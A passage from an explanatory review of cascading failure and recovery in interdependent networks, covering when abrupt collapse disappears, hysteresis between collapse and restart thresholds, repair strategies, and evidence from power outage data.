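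Berezin, Bashan and Havlin published a formal comment on the paper by Son and colleagues in 2013, which Shekhtman, Danziger and colleagues (2018) cite in their review *Robustness of spatial networks and networks of networks*. The two sides' simulation results are compatible. Li and colleagues, who include Bashan and Havlin, place the finding of Son and colleagues at r = 0 on their own scale, where they also find a continuous transition. The two models differ slightly at that point because the lattices of Li and colleagues are identical and behave exactly like one lattice, while those of Son and colleagues have different gaps, so damage can still pass between them.

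Bashan and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, in which partners may be anywhere in the other lattice. Even a very small share of dependent nodes then produces a jump, although the jump shrinks as the share does. This happens because the giant component of a single lattice shrinks much more steeply near its threshold than that of a random network, and the slope is infinite at the threshold. A small loss in one lattice therefore causes a far larger loss in the other, even if only a few nodes pass it on. In a random network, the slope is finite, so a sufficiently small share of dependent nodes keeps the feedback weak. When half of the nodes are dependent, random networks with k = 4 have no jump, but coupled lattices collapse while about half of their nodes are still in the giant component.

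Researchers still disagree about which model resembles real infrastructure. Son and colleagues suggest that real networks, being local, may behave more like their lattices. Shekhtman and colleagues conclude that spatial networks are more likely to fail abruptly than networks without a geography. The answer depends on the length of the dependency links, which a map of connectivity links does not show. A substation that relies on equipment next door is close to the model of Son and colleagues, but one that relies on a control centre hundreds of kilometres away is closer to the model of Bashan and colleagues.

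### Shared links and paired hubs

Two randomly wired networks have practically no links in common, but real networks can share links. For example, where a data cable runs alongside a power line, the line links two stations and the cable links their computers. A chain of such shared links is a route in both networks. If the networks share all their links, the mutual giant component is the ordinary giant component of one network, and its transition is continuous.

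Partial sharing helps too. Suppose each node has four links on average, two of which are shared. The shared links alone then form a random network with a mean degree of two, whose giant component survives until p falls to 0.5. A mutual giant component must therefore survive at least until that point, while a pair without shared links collapses at p = 0.614.

In *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015), Radicchi separates any coupled system into the links that both networks share and the links that only one of them has. The transition is continuous if the shared links dominate, but the review *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (2016) reports that it is abrupt, even in small networks, if the others do. Radicchi found smooth transitions in networks built from human protein interactions, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and air routes between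 major US airports. These examples show that real networks can share enough links to avoid an abrupt collapse, but the failures were modelled rather than observed, on the assumption that each node fails with its partner.

Pairing hubs with hubs, so that they no longer depend on poorly connected partners, has a more limited effect. *Triple Point in Correlated Interdependent Networks* (Valdez, Macri and colleagues, 2013) pairs the best-connected nodes of two scale-free networks with each other and the rest at random. Each network has a million nodes, with 2 to 1,000 links per node.

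Pairing only the top 0.0218% of nodes in this way, about 218 in a million, turns the main drop into a rapid but continuous decline. The paired hubs still hold together a core of at most about 0.1% of the nodes, which collapses abruptly at a lower value of p. By then, users have practically lost service. The protection applies to random failure, but not necessarily to deliberate attacks on hubs.

### Islands and backup supplies

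In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) tested whether the jump comes from the strict rule that every node outside the giant component fails. They let a node work if it belongs to any connected group of at least s working nodes in its own network and its partner works too.

With s = 2, a node needs only one working neighbour, and the transition is continuous. For Erdős–Rényi networks, the threshold is 1/k, the same as for a single network. With s = 3 or more, the jump returns. When few nodes are working, the chance that a node has one working neighbour is proportional to the share of nodes that work, but the chance that it belongs to a group of three is proportional to the square of that share, so the curve starts out flat, as it does under the original rule. Letting islands work therefore lowers the threshold,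 and smaller islands lower it further, but this removes the jump in random networks only if groups of two can work.

This result changes when the networks are laid out in space. On coupled lattices where groups of four or more nodes keep working, Di Muro and colleagues found no transition when dependency links were short. The damaged system broke into many separate working areas, and the total number of working nodes declined smoothly. A continuous transition appeared when the range of the dependency links reached about 15 lattice steps, and an abrupt one at about 18. Under the original rule, measured in the same way, the abrupt transition began at 11.

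Backup equipment is another way to keep islands working. In *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016) reinforce a randomly chosen share ρ of the nodes in each network. A reinforced node has an alternative supply, such as a satellite connection, and keeps its whole cluster supplied even when the cluster is cut off from the giant component. It can do this only if its partner in the other network still works.

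For the fully coupled pair, this changes one term in the equation:

P = p(1 − (1 − ρ)exp(−kP))².

P now stands for the share of nodes in the giant component or in a cluster with a reinforced node. A node fails to get service from its own network only if it is not reinforced and none of its links leads to a supplied node. Repeating the earlier tangency calculation gives

exp(kP) = (1 − ρ)(1 + 2kP).

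A jump requires a solution to this equation. The ratio exp(kP)/(1 + 2kP) is smallest at kP = 1/2, where it equals √e/2, or 0.8244. If 1 − ρ is below this value, there is no solution. The critical share of reinforced nodes is therefore 1 − 0.8244 = 0.1756, whatever the mean degree. Above this share, the working share declines smoothly and never reaches zero, because some reinforced nodes have partners that are also reinforced.

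The upper bound of 0.1756 applies only to a pair of Erdős–Rényi networks, or to other random networks with many links per node, although Yuan and colleagues call it universal. The critical share can be higher in sparse networks, and it approaches 0.282 when nearly every node has only two links. For three fully interdependent Erdős–Rényi networks, it is 0.35. Partial dependence lowers the critical share, and Yuan and colleagues' formula gives about 0.07 for k = 4 when 80% of the nodes are dependent.

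They also tried the method on a map of the US power grid with 4,941 nodes. They had no data on the network the grid depends on, so they coupled the grid to artificial networks, with 65% of the nodes dependent. When the artificial network was scale-free, reinforcing about 2% of the nodes was enough to remove the jump. The test modelled broken connections but not overloads, which power-flow models include. It also assumed that one reinforced node could supply a cluster of any size, whereas a real backup generator has limited capacity. The critical shares of reinforced nodes are therefore better read as minimum requirements than as design targets.

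The table lists the conditions that remove or weaken the jump, together with the evidence for each.

| Condition | Effect on the jump | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only some nodes depend on a partner, random networks | Disappears at or below a critical share: 50% in both networks for k = 4, or 20.8% in one network if the other depends on it fully | Theory and simulation: Bashan and colleagues; Parshani and colleagues |
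| Only some nodes depend on a partner, lattices with partners anywhere | Shrinks, but remains for any share above zero | Theory and simulation: Bashan and colleagues |
| Dependency links inside one network with three connectivity links per node | Disappears when at most a quarter of the nodes have one | Exact solution: Goltsev and Dorogovtsev |
| Short dependency links between lattices | Disappears below about 8 lattice units | Simulation and approximate theory: Li and colleagues |
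| Partners in the same place, lattices with different gaps | Absent, and the transition is less sharp than in one lattice | Simulation: Son and colleagues |
| Links shared by both networks | Disappears when shared links dominate | Theory, applied to real wiring: *Percolation in real interdependent networks* |
| Hubs that depend on hubs | The main drop becomes continuous, but a core of about 0.1% still collapses abruptly | Theory and simulation: Valdez and colleagues |
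| Small groups keep working, random networks | Disappears if groups of two can work, remains if the minimum is three or more | Theory and simulation: Di Muro and colleagues |
| Reinforced nodes | Disappears above 17.56% for two Erdős–Rényi networks; sparse networks of other kinds can need more | Theory and simulation, with one test on a real grid map: Yuan and colleagues |

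## Why restarting takes more than staying up

The calculations so far follow a system as it collapses. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues has two rules, which *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes as the internal and external rules of failure. Neither determines when a failed node restarts, so finding where a coupled pair of networks recovers requires another rule for when nodes switch back on.

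Whether restarting takes more than staying up depends on the rule for when repaired nodes start working again. If they work as soon as they form a mutual giant component, the pair of networks collapses and recovers abruptly at the same threshold, without hysteresis. Baxter, Cellai and colleagues (2016) point out in *A unified approach to percolation processes on multiplex networks* that building the system up gives the same giant cluster as cutting it down, because whether two nodes have a route in both networks depends only on which nodes and links are present.

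Suppose that a node starts only if it already has a working neighbour in each network. After a complete collapse no node has one, so nothing starts, even if crews have repaired every node and link. This collapsed state is the stable solution P = 0 of the earlier equation. Under this rule, the pair therefore has no recovery threshold.

### What hysteresis needs besides a jump

Hysteresis requires a rule for switching on and a range of conditions in which two states are stable, and a jump does not guarantee either. *Hysteresis and criticality in hybrid percolation transitions* (Park, Yi and Kahng, 2020) describes two systems that jump without hysteresis. One is the Kuramoto model, in which oscillators pull each other into a common rhythm. If their natural frequencies are spread evenly over a range, a large synchronised group appears suddenly at a critical coupling strength. Only one state is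 possible on either side of that value, so the group disappears at the same coupling strength at which it appeared. The other is a class of magnetic colloids in which the energy landscape becomes flat at the transition, so the system has no old state to stay in.

For cascades in interdependent networks, Park and colleagues write that the reverse process "may not be well defined", which makes it hard to check for hysteresis. They studied a different model, in which clusters merge as links are added, a restriction limits the growth of the largest ones, and the giant cluster appears abruptly. To reverse the process, they removed links under two alternative restrictions. Under one, the process froze while the largest cluster still held a finite share of the nodes. Under the other, that cluster shrank smoothly to zero. Both produced a hysteresis loop, but its shape depended on the restriction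 and on how far growth had gone before the reversal. The reliability of a prediction about restarting therefore depends on the restart rule it assumes.

### A model with sources

Min and Goh (2014) give such a rule in *Multiple resource demands and viability in multiplex networks*. In their model, a node needs two resources, as a city needs water and electricity, and each resource travels through its own layer of links. This is the coupled pair with each node and its partner merged into one node that has two kinds of connectivity link. A randomly chosen fraction ρ of the nodes are sources, which produce both resources and always work. Any other node works only if it can reach a source in each layer through a chain of working nodes.

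Min and Goh use two procedures to find which nodes work:

- Switching off starts with every node working. It removes the nodes that cannot reach a source in one of the layers, then checks the rest again until no more drop out.
- Switching on starts with only the sources working. It adds every node that has a working neighbour in both layers, and repeats until no more can start.

Any node that can switch on from a cold start would also stay on if the network were already running, but the reverse is not always true. For example, two towns might each need both water and power to run. The first gets water from outside and pumps some to the second, while the second gets electricity from outside and sends some to the first. Once both are running, each has everything it needs. From a cold start, the first has no power for its pumps and the second has no water, so neither can start.

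Let V be the share of nodes that work and z the mean degree in each layer. A node works if it is a source, which has probability ρ. Otherwise it needs at least one link to a working node in each layer. For two independently wired Erdős–Rényi layers, the probability of this has the same form as for the coupled pair, which gives

V = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − exp(−zV))².

With ρ = 0, this becomes the equation for the coupled pair without initial damage. The sources add a constant that raises the curve above the origin, so the collapsed state is slightly above zero and growth can start from it.

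The two procedures lead to different solutions of this equation. With ρ = 0.04 and z = 2.5, the solutions are 0.057, 0.264 and 0.684. Switching on starts at V = 0.04. Repeatedly putting the current value into the right side gives 0.049, 0.053 and 0.055, and the sequence converges to 0.057. Switching off starts at V = 1, and the sequence falls through 0.849 and 0.784 to 0.684. The same sources and links can thus support 6% of the nodes or 68%, depending on where the system started.

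Min and Goh picture the two outcomes as valleys. The system rolls downhill from its starting point and stays in the valley it reaches. The middle solution, 0.264, is the ridge between them. Restarting this network without adding links would require bringing roughly a quarter of the nodes into service at once, because in the equation any smaller start returns to 6%.

Two valleys do not always produce a hysteresis loop. Park and colleagues note that, depending on the process and how fast conditions change, a discontinuous transition can instead show a single jump at the point where both states are equally favoured. In Min and Goh's landscape, the valleys are equally deep at about z = 2.43. Given enough time, a system with disturbances strong enough to carry it over the ridge would switch near that value in both directions. Min and Goh's procedures include no such disturbances, so a collapsed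 network stays down until its valley disappears.

Only the network as a whole has memory, because a single node's neighbours fully determine whether it can run in the model. *Collective Hysteresis and Multistability in Threshold Networks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of hysteresis from the kind in models that give each node two stable states before connecting them. The paper builds on Kaye's work on the dawn chorus, in which birds with different thresholds start and stop singing in response to each other.

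### Down and up again with 4% sources

The table shows a network with ρ = 0.04, first as it loses links at random and then as crews add random links. Except for the thresholds and solutions that Min and Goh report, the numbers in this and the following parts are illustrative calculations from the published equations.

| Links per node in each layer (z) | Share working on the way down | Share working on the way up |
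|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 96% | 96% |
| 3.00 | 86% | 86% |
| 2.75 | 80% | 6.8% |
| 2.50 | 68% | 5.7% |
| 2.40 | 59% | 5.4% |
| 2.30 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2.00 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

As z falls, the working state disappears at z ≈ 2.35, where V drops from 47% to 5%, through the same kind of tangency that destroyed the coupled pair. When z rises again, the low state persists well past that point and ends at a second tangency, at z ≈ 2.88, where V jumps from 9% to 83%. Between the two thresholds, an observer cannot tell from the number of links whether the system is up or down.

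Crews who raise z from 2.40 to 2.75 add about 15% more links but bring only 1.4% of the nodes back into service. Adding another 5% brings back most of the network.

### Does recovery take more repair than the damage?

Min and Goh conclude that restoring a collapsed network to its earlier level takes many more links than it had before the collapse, and they warn that recovery "can be exceedingly costly". How much recovery takes compared with the damage depends on where the system started.

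A network that starts at z = 2.5 collapses after losing only about 0.15 links per node. Putting those links back returns z to 2.5, but the network stays down, with 6% of its nodes working. It recovers only after crews have added about 0.53 links per node, more than three times the loss.

A network that starts at z = 4 collapses after losing about 1.65 links per node. Adding back the same 0.53 links per node, about a third of the loss, restarts it. Service then returns to 83%, and restoring the original 96% requires replacing all 1.65.

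The recovery threshold is 2.88 links per node. A network that had more than this before the damage restarts before crews have replaced all the lost links. A network that had between 2.35 and 2.88 can restart only with more links than it had before the damage. Damage that continues after the collapse does not change this, since each further lost link adds one link to the total loss and one to the repair needed.

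Recovery requires adding far more links than the damage removed only if the network was already close to collapse. The gap between the collapse and recovery thresholds is the same for every starting point. To recover, the network needs 0.53 more links per node than it had when it failed, an increase of 22%. This figure assumes that crews place links at random, and choosing repairs more carefully could lower it.

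Adding sources instead of links can also restart the network. At z = 2.5, raising the share of sources from 4% to about 5.8% is enough. The extra sources can then be removed, because the working state persists with only 4%. In principle, temporary equipment could restart a system this way, provided it can supply both resources.

### Few sources make restarting very hard

When sources are rare, few nodes work in the collapsed state, and the chance that a node has a working neighbour in each layer is close to (zV)². The equation becomes V ≈ ρ + z²V². This quadratic has a solution only while 4ρz² is at most 1, so the low state disappears, and the network restarts, at about

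z = 1/(2√ρ).

At that point V is about 2ρ, so the sources have switched on only about as many nodes as there are sources. Reducing the number of sources by a factor of 100 increases the required number of links by a factor of 10. The approximation is best for very small ρ. At ρ = 0.04 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.88.

| Share of sources (ρ) | Collapse threshold (z) | Recovery threshold (z) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
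| 0.01% | 2.46 | 50.3 | 47.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.45 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| 1% | 2.43 | 5.30 | 2.87 |
| 2% | 2.41 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| 4% | 2.35 | 2.88 | 0.53 |
| 8% | 2.23 | 2.25 | 0.02 |
| 8.8% | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0 |

The share of sources hardly affects the collapse threshold. Min and Goh note that above 2.455 links per node, the threshold of the coupled pair, a working network stays up with any share of sources above zero. The share affects recovery much more, which an operator could easily overlook. At z = 4, cutting the sources from 4% to 1% lowers the working share by about 0.1 percentage points but raises the recovery threshold from 2.88 to 5.30, more links per node than the network has. If anything then shuts the whole network down, even briefly and without damaging any links, it cannot restart.

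Each source in the model has unlimited capacity, so one source could supply the entire network, which no real power station can do. A source must also run without help from either layer. A power station that needs outside electricity or control signals to start would not count as a source, so the relevant ρ for a real system may be much smaller than its share of power stations.

#### Where the gap closes

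The two thresholds exist because the curve on the right side of the equation first bends upwards and then downwards, so a straight line can cross it three times. The curve bends upwards while the chance of a working neighbour in one layer is below one half. Three crossings are impossible if the curve is no steeper than the line at the point where it starts to bend downwards. In the limiting case, the curve touches the line at that point with slope 1.

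At the point where the bend changes, exp(−zV) = 1/2, so zV = ln 2. The slope of the curve is then z(1 − ρ)/2, and setting it to 1 gives z = 2/(1 − ρ). Putting both results into the equation leads to the values of Min and Goh:

ρ = (2 ln 2 − 1)/(2 ln 2 + 3) ≈ 0.088 and z = ln 2 + 3/2 ≈ 2.193.

When the source share is above 8.8%, the jump, the second stable state and the hysteresis all disappear, and the working share changes smoothly in both directions.

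A single layer never shows hysteresis. Its equation is V = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − exp(−zV)), without the square in the two-layer equation. The right-hand side equals ρ at V = 0, which is above the line y = V, and its slope decreases as V grows, so it crosses the line exactly once. One working neighbour is enough to start a node, which can then start others. With two layers, a node next to the working core usually has a working neighbour in only one layer, so it stays off until it has one in the other layer too.

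The problem gets worse when nodes need more kinds of resources. For three layers, the same calculation gives a critical source share of 16.1%, at z = 2.68. Min and Goh's general formula for this share gives 41%, but that is the working share V at the critical point.

Min and Goh also consider sources that each supply only one resource. Their equation for this case is the same one Yuan and colleagues later derived for reinforced nodes, so the critical share is again 17.6% for each resource. They print 0.347, which does not satisfy their equation. Backup supplies that prevent an abrupt collapse therefore also remove the separate recovery threshold, because they leave enough working nodes to restart from.

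### When switching on and off follow different equations

In Min and Goh's random networks, both procedures lead to solutions of the same equation. In *Weak percolation on multiplex networks*, Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2013) describe a model in which the two procedures have different equations. They call it weak percolation because a node needs only one active neighbour in each layer, not a route to a source. A share f of the nodes is always active. Pruning starts with all nodes active and removes those that have no active neighbour in at least one layer, while activation starts with only the share f active and adds nodes that have an active neighbour in every layer.

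Pruning and activation can give different results for the same two nodes. Suppose the nodes are each other's only neighbours in the first layer, and each is linked to some other active node in the second. Pruning keeps both nodes because each supports the other, but activation can't start either one, because each needs the other to be active first.

For two Erdős–Rényi layers, the activation equation is the same as Min and Goh's, with f in place of ρ, so it has the same jump and critical point. The pruning equation has no jump for two layers. With f = 0.04 and 2.5 links per node in each layer, pruning leaves 81% of the nodes active, compared with 6% for activation. At two links per node, where the sources model has only a collapsed state, pruning still leaves 66% active. With three layers, pruning can also produce a jump.

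The appropriate rule for switching off depends on what flows through the links. Two substations cannot keep each other supplied with electricity if no generator is connected to them, so requiring a route to a source suits power and water better. Weak percolation is more plausible for activity that neighbours can sustain among themselves, such as the social mobilisation that Baxter and colleagues mention. They also propose activation as a model of infrastructure repair, and the two models agree on activation.

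#### Shared links

Links that run between the same two nodes in both layers help a network to restart. In *Link overlap, viability, and mutual percolation in multiplex networks*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2014) call a group of nodes joined by such links an overlap cluster. Once one member works, it can pass both resources to its neighbours, and the whole cluster switches on. The flat start of the curve disappears, because a single link to a working node can now be enough to switch a node on. When 2% of nodes are sources, a network without shared links restarts at 3.87 links per node. If an average of 0.2 of each node's links are shared, it restarts at 3.33.

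An overlap cluster also stays up more easily than it starts, for the same reason as the two towns. If one member receives water from outside and another receives electricity, a running cluster can distribute both, but no member has what it needs for a cold start. Min and colleagues therefore need different equations for collapse and recovery, even with the rule that every node must reach a source. As they varied the number of links, they found that some networks jump in both directions, some change smoothly in both, and some jump in one and change smoothly in the other.

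Sharing links also affects the original collapse. As the shared fraction rises from zero to one, the threshold for a mutual giant component falls from 2.455 links per node to 1, and the jump shrinks from 51% of the nodes to zero. According to Min and colleagues, the jump in random networks vanishes only when every link is shared. Cellai and colleagues had predicted in 2013 that the transition becomes continuous at high but incomplete overlap. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to equations of the switching-on type, which leave out clusters whose members obtain the two resources at different points.

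*Towards real-world complexity* (Lee, Min and Goh, 2015) cites two social networks among players of the online game Pardus, in which 16% of all linked pairs were linked in both. The basic model leaves out this overlap, which affects how much more a real system needs to restart than to stay up.

#### A gap without a jump

On lattices, collapse and recovery can happen at different thresholds even though neither is abrupt. *Critical behaviors of cascading dynamics on multiplex two-dimensional lattices* (Choi, Min and Goh, 2023) reports simulations of two square lattices with up to 800 × 800 nodes. Each possible link was present with probability p, independently in each lattice, and every node on the boundary was a source. The giant cluster of working nodes disappeared at p = 0.576 when nodes switched off and appeared at p = 0.674 when they switched on. Its size changed continuously at both thresholds.

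In the range between them, the lattice has a giant working cluster if it was running before and none if it was not. This is hysteresis without a jump, the reverse of the synchronised oscillators. Choi and colleagues attribute the hysteresis to how large working clusters form. Switching on spreads mainly where both lattices link the same two nodes, because a newly working node can then immediately supply its neighbour with both resources. These double links alone would span the lattice only at p = 0.707, where p² reaches the single-lattice threshold of one half, and other routes lower this slightly. During switching off, clusters whose members receive the two resources by separate routes can also survive, and they need far fewer links.

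## How repair works when each network needs the other

In Min and Goh's model, nothing new breaks while crews make repairs. Real equipment keeps failing during repairs, so the share of nodes in service depends on the relative rates of failure and repair. If repairs also need something from another network, such as passable roads or electricity, damage to that network can slow them.

### Failure and repair in one network

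Majdandzic, Podobnik and colleagues (2014), in *Spontaneous recovery in dynamical networks*, modelled a single network whose nodes continually fail and recover. A node can fail because of an internal fault or, with some probability, because too few of its neighbours are working. In both cases it recovers after a certain time.

A version in *Impact of embedding on predictability of failure-recovery dynamics in networks* (2016) is simple enough to solve exactly. Let a be the share of failed nodes, and measure time so that a failed node recovers at rate 1. A working node fails by itself at rate h. It fails at an additional rate c if its neighbourhood is down, which has probability a², as for a node with two neighbours that have both failed. In a steady state, recoveries equal failures:

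a = h(1 − a) + ca²(1 − a).

If c is below 27/8 (3.375), there is one steady state for each value of h. Above that threshold, some values of h allow two stable states. For example, at c = 3.8, the failed share grows gradually to 21% as h rises to 0.098, then jumps to 58%. When h is lowered again, the failed share declines gradually to 47% at h = 0.047, then drops to 6%. If c is greater than 4, the collapsed state persists even at h = 0, when no node fails by itself, because failed neighbourhoods bring nodes down as fast as they recover.

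Spontaneous recovery occurs in small networks, where a chance run of failures or recoveries can move the network from one state to the other. A large network stays in whichever state it is in. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* describes small networks as flipping between a mostly active and a mostly inactive state. According to *Network Risk and Forecasting Power in Phase-Flipping Dynamical Networks* (2014), this flipping gradually disappears as repair times become more variable. In *Failure-recovery model with competition between failures in complex networks*, Valdez, Di Muro and Braunstein (2016) found conditions under which the share of working nodes keeps oscillating.

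### Two networks and four states

Majdandzic, Braunstein and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks*, extended the model to two networks, A and B, in which each node has a partner in the other. A node can now fail in three ways:

- an internal fault, which lasts 100 time units in their simulations;
- a neighbourhood failure, which can happen when at most m of its neighbours are working, and lasts one time unit;
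- a dependency failure, which can happen when its partner is down, and also lasts one time unit.

When a node's partner fails, the node always fails too in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, but only with probability r_d in the model of Majdandzic and colleagues. Majdandzic and colleagues chose a low r_d, 0.15 in their main example, because total collapse becomes the only stable state when r_d is too high.

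Their equations use p*, the share of nodes with an internal fault. The preprint gives p* as exp(−pτ), where p is the rate of internal faults and τ is how long each one lasts, but this would make every node faulty when there are no faults (p = 0). The expression is the probability that a node has had no internal fault during the last τ time units, so the faulty share must be 1 − exp(−pτ). The figures in *Network Risk and Forecasting Power* confirm this, giving a share of 0.277 for τ = 50 and p = 0.0065, where the printed formula would give 0.723. The error does not affect the rest of the analysis, because both the preprint and the version published in 2016 treat p* as the faulty share itself.

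A node works if it has escaped all three kinds of failure. Treating these as independent gives the working share of A:

z_A = (1 − p*_A) × (1 − r_d(1 − z_B)) × (1 − rF).

F is the probability that at most m neighbours are working, and r is the probability of failing in that case. The equation for B is the same with A and B swapped. The main example has 16 links per node, m = 8 and r = 0.6. When 16% of the nodes in each network have internal faults, solving the two equations numerically gives four stable states. The percentages in the next two tables are illustrative calculations from the published equations.

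| State | Working share of A | Working share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both up | 81% | 81% |
| A up, B down | 75% | 36% |
| A down, B up | 36% | 75% |
| Both down | 32% | 32% |

The state of the pair depends on its history. As internal damage changes, the pair can move from both up or both down to any of the other three states, but from either mixed state it can move only to both up or both down. That makes ten possible transitions. In the two missing transitions, one network would fail just as the other recovered. These can't happen because more damage to A also harms B through the dependency links, so a change that makes A fail cannot also make B recover.

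The regions where these states exist overlap, so two, three or all four can be stable under the same conditions. In the example, all four are stable when about 15% to 20% of the nodes in each network have internal faults.

Coupling also moves the thresholds:

| | Collapses when internal faults exceed | Recovers when they fall below |
|---|---|---|
| One network alone | 28% | 17.5% |
| Two coupled networks, equally damaged | 24% | 9.4% |

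Each network adds to the other's failures, so the pair collapses at a lower level of damage and must be in better condition to restart. The gap between the collapse and restart thresholds widens from about 11 to 15 percentage points, even though a failed partner brings a node down only 15% of the time.

### The cheapest way to restart both networks

If both networks are down and repairs are expensive, crews need to know where to begin. Majdandzic and colleagues assume that crews can repair only internal faults, and that the other two kinds of failure clear up when conditions improve. They also assume that crews finish before many of the repaired nodes fail again.

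The state of the two networks can be plotted as a point, with the faulty share of A on the horizontal axis and the faulty share of B on the vertical axis. Repairs to A move the point left, and repairs to B move it down. The number of repairs is the sum of the two movements, like the distance a taxi drives on a rectangular street grid. The plan with the fewest repairs therefore takes the shortest grid route to the region where both networks recover. The order of the repairs doesn't change the total.

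Suppose that 22% of the nodes in each network are faulty and both networks are down. If crews treat the networks equally, they have to reduce the faults in each to 9.4%, which takes repairs equal to 25% of the nodes in one network. Reducing the faults to 8.3% in A and only 15.4% in B takes fewer repairs, equal to 20% of the nodes in one network. A then restarts even though B is still down. Once A is working, it causes fewer dependency failures in B, so B restarts too, with more faults than it could have tolerated on its own.

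That target is a triple point, where the boundary at which the both-down state disappears meets the boundary at which B recovers with A already up. The recovered region has a corner there that extends towards higher damage, so it is often the nearest point. A second triple point, with the roles of A and B reversed, is equally good when the two networks are alike and both badly damaged. If A already has less than 8.3% of its nodes faulty, crews only need to repair B.

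Whether the restart lasts depends on the rate of new faults. If new faults return both networks to 22%, the pair stays up, because it collapses only at 24%. If the fault rate is high enough to bring them to 24%, the pair would eventually collapse again, however well the crews chose their targets. The calculation also assumes that every repair costs the same and that the operator knows how strongly failures spread within and between the networks.

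### A test on government debt

Majdandzic and colleagues compared the model with prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a government failing to pay its debts. Each country is a node, and Europe and Latin America are the two networks. A country counts as active on a given day if the price of its swap rose over the previous 252 business days. High activity therefore means many governments look riskier than they did a year earlier.

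The data run from June 2005 to February 2014. The preprint reports 26 countries, 18 of them European. The published version reports 25, 17 of them in the European Union, but its list still has 18 European countries, including Ukraine, which is not an EU member.

Both regions spent most of the period at either high or low activity and moved quickly between the two, sometimes together and sometimes separately. Simulated pairs of 100-node networks behave similarly. The published version adds that fluctuations in the real data are largest at a certain level of activity, as the model predicts.

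This is weak evidence for the model. A shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis raises the price of insuring most governments at once, which can produce the same two levels of activity without any spread from country to country. The record is also short, with fewer than nine separate windows of 252 business days. Most importantly, the researchers could not raise and lower the rate of failure to see whether the regions switched at different values, so the data do not test for hysteresis, and they do not test the repair strategy either.

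### Repair while the cascade is running

Crews may be able to intervene before a cascade has finished. In *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2015) added repair to Buldyrev and colleagues' model of two coupled networks, starting with the first stage of the cascade. After each round of failures, they repair each failed pair on the edge of the working system with probability γ. A pair is on the edge if each of its two nodes has a link to the giant component of its own network.

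Repair is limited to the edge of the giant component because a repaired node elsewhere would not be connected to it and would fail again. *Enhancing robustness of interdependent network under recovery based on a two-layer-protection strategy* describes the same problem, in which a revived node outside the largest cluster stops working and causes its partner to fail too. Badly placed repairs can therefore start small cascades.

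Under this rule, the two networks either recover completely or collapse completely, because repairs continue as long as a working core has failed node pairs on its edge. If the initial damage is light, the networks survive even without repairs. If it is heavier, they survive only if γ is above a critical value. After the heaviest damage, they collapse even if crews repair every node pair on the edge at every stage.

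For networks with exactly five links per node, the collapse threshold without repair is p = 0.474 (an illustrative calculation), so the pair survives a random failure of up to about 53% of the nodes. With repair at γ = 0.5, the threshold falls to between 0.391 and 0.392 in the theory of Di Muro and colleagues, so the pair survives the failure of almost 61%. In simulations the pair survives slightly larger failures, because repaired nodes also regain their links to one another, which the theory leaves out.

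Repair also makes slow settling, one of the warning signs described earlier, less useful for judging whether the system is close to collapse. A cascade without repair takes many stages only near the threshold, but repair makes it take many stages well above the threshold too, because the last few failed nodes take a long time to restore.

This rule can prevent a collapse but cannot reverse one, because once the core has gone there is no edge to repair from. It also requires crews to work as fast as the failures spread. La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (2018), in *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks*, point out that repairs can take so long that the system breaks down first.

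One proposed strategy is to reconnect working fragments instead of repairing failed nodes, and only in one network, preferably one where new connections are quick to make, such as a communication network. Each fragment that breaks off is reattached with probability γ, by two links if it has more than one node. In simulations of two scale-free networks with about three links per node, the pair collapsed after losing 20% of its nodes when no fragments were reattached, but survived until the loss reached 80% when all of them were. The abrupt jump at collapse became smaller as γ increased, but disappeared only at γ = 1.

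In *Enhancing resilience of interdependent networks by healing*, Stippinger and Kertész (2013) let the network build new routes around the damage. They start with two square lattices whose nodes have partners anywhere in the other lattice, and remove nodes one at a time. After each failure, any two working neighbours of a lost node form a new link with probability w. Small values of w delay the collapse. The paper's fitted formula implies that with w = 0.05, the lattices can lose about three percentage points more of their nodes before collapsing. At about w = 0.35, a smooth decline replaces the abrupt final collapse.

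A short calculation gives nearly the same critical value. A lost node with k neighbours takes k links with it, one from each neighbour. Those neighbours form k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, so healing creates wk(k − 1)/2 new links on average, each of which adds a link to two nodes. The neighbours regain as many link ends as they lost when

wk(k − 1) = k, or w = 1/(k − 1).

For a square lattice, k = 4 and w = 1/3. Healing thus removes the jump when it replaces connections about as fast as failures destroy them. Above the critical value of w, however, the new links increasingly join distant nodes. That may be realistic for firms looking for new suppliers, but not for power lines. Stippinger and Kertész list these long links and the unlimited range of the dependency links among the unrealistic features of their model.

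### Slower repairs after large storms

In all these models, failures spread from one network to the other. Danziger and Barabási (2022) argue in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks* that there is little convincing evidence of such cascades in real infrastructure, and better evidence of a different kind of dependence, which they call recovery coupling. One network takes longer to repair when another is down, even if failures do not spread between them. For example, a blocked road does not cause a power cut, but it can delay the crew sent to fix one.

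They start with a network without coupling. If each failed node has the same chance of being repaired in the next hour, twice as many failures lead to twice as many repairs per hour. They call this linear response elastic, by analogy with a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched.

To test it, Danziger and Barabási built software that continually recorded the outage maps of electricity companies across the United States. During 2019 it recorded the place, time and duration of more than 5 million outages. One incident counts as one outage, however many customers lose power. They then compared the number of repairs with the number of outages in two-hour windows. For most companies, the repair response was linear 95% of the time.

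Repair was not linear during many large disruptions, such as a July 2019 windstorm in the northern Midwest that caused over 55,000 outages. Crews completed fewer repairs during these events than expected from the usual rate. The shortfall appears across the 30 companies with the most outages. In their 2020 preprint, Danziger and Barabási wrote that all large events "collapse on a single nonlinear curve". The published paper claims only that the events show similar nonlinear behaviour.

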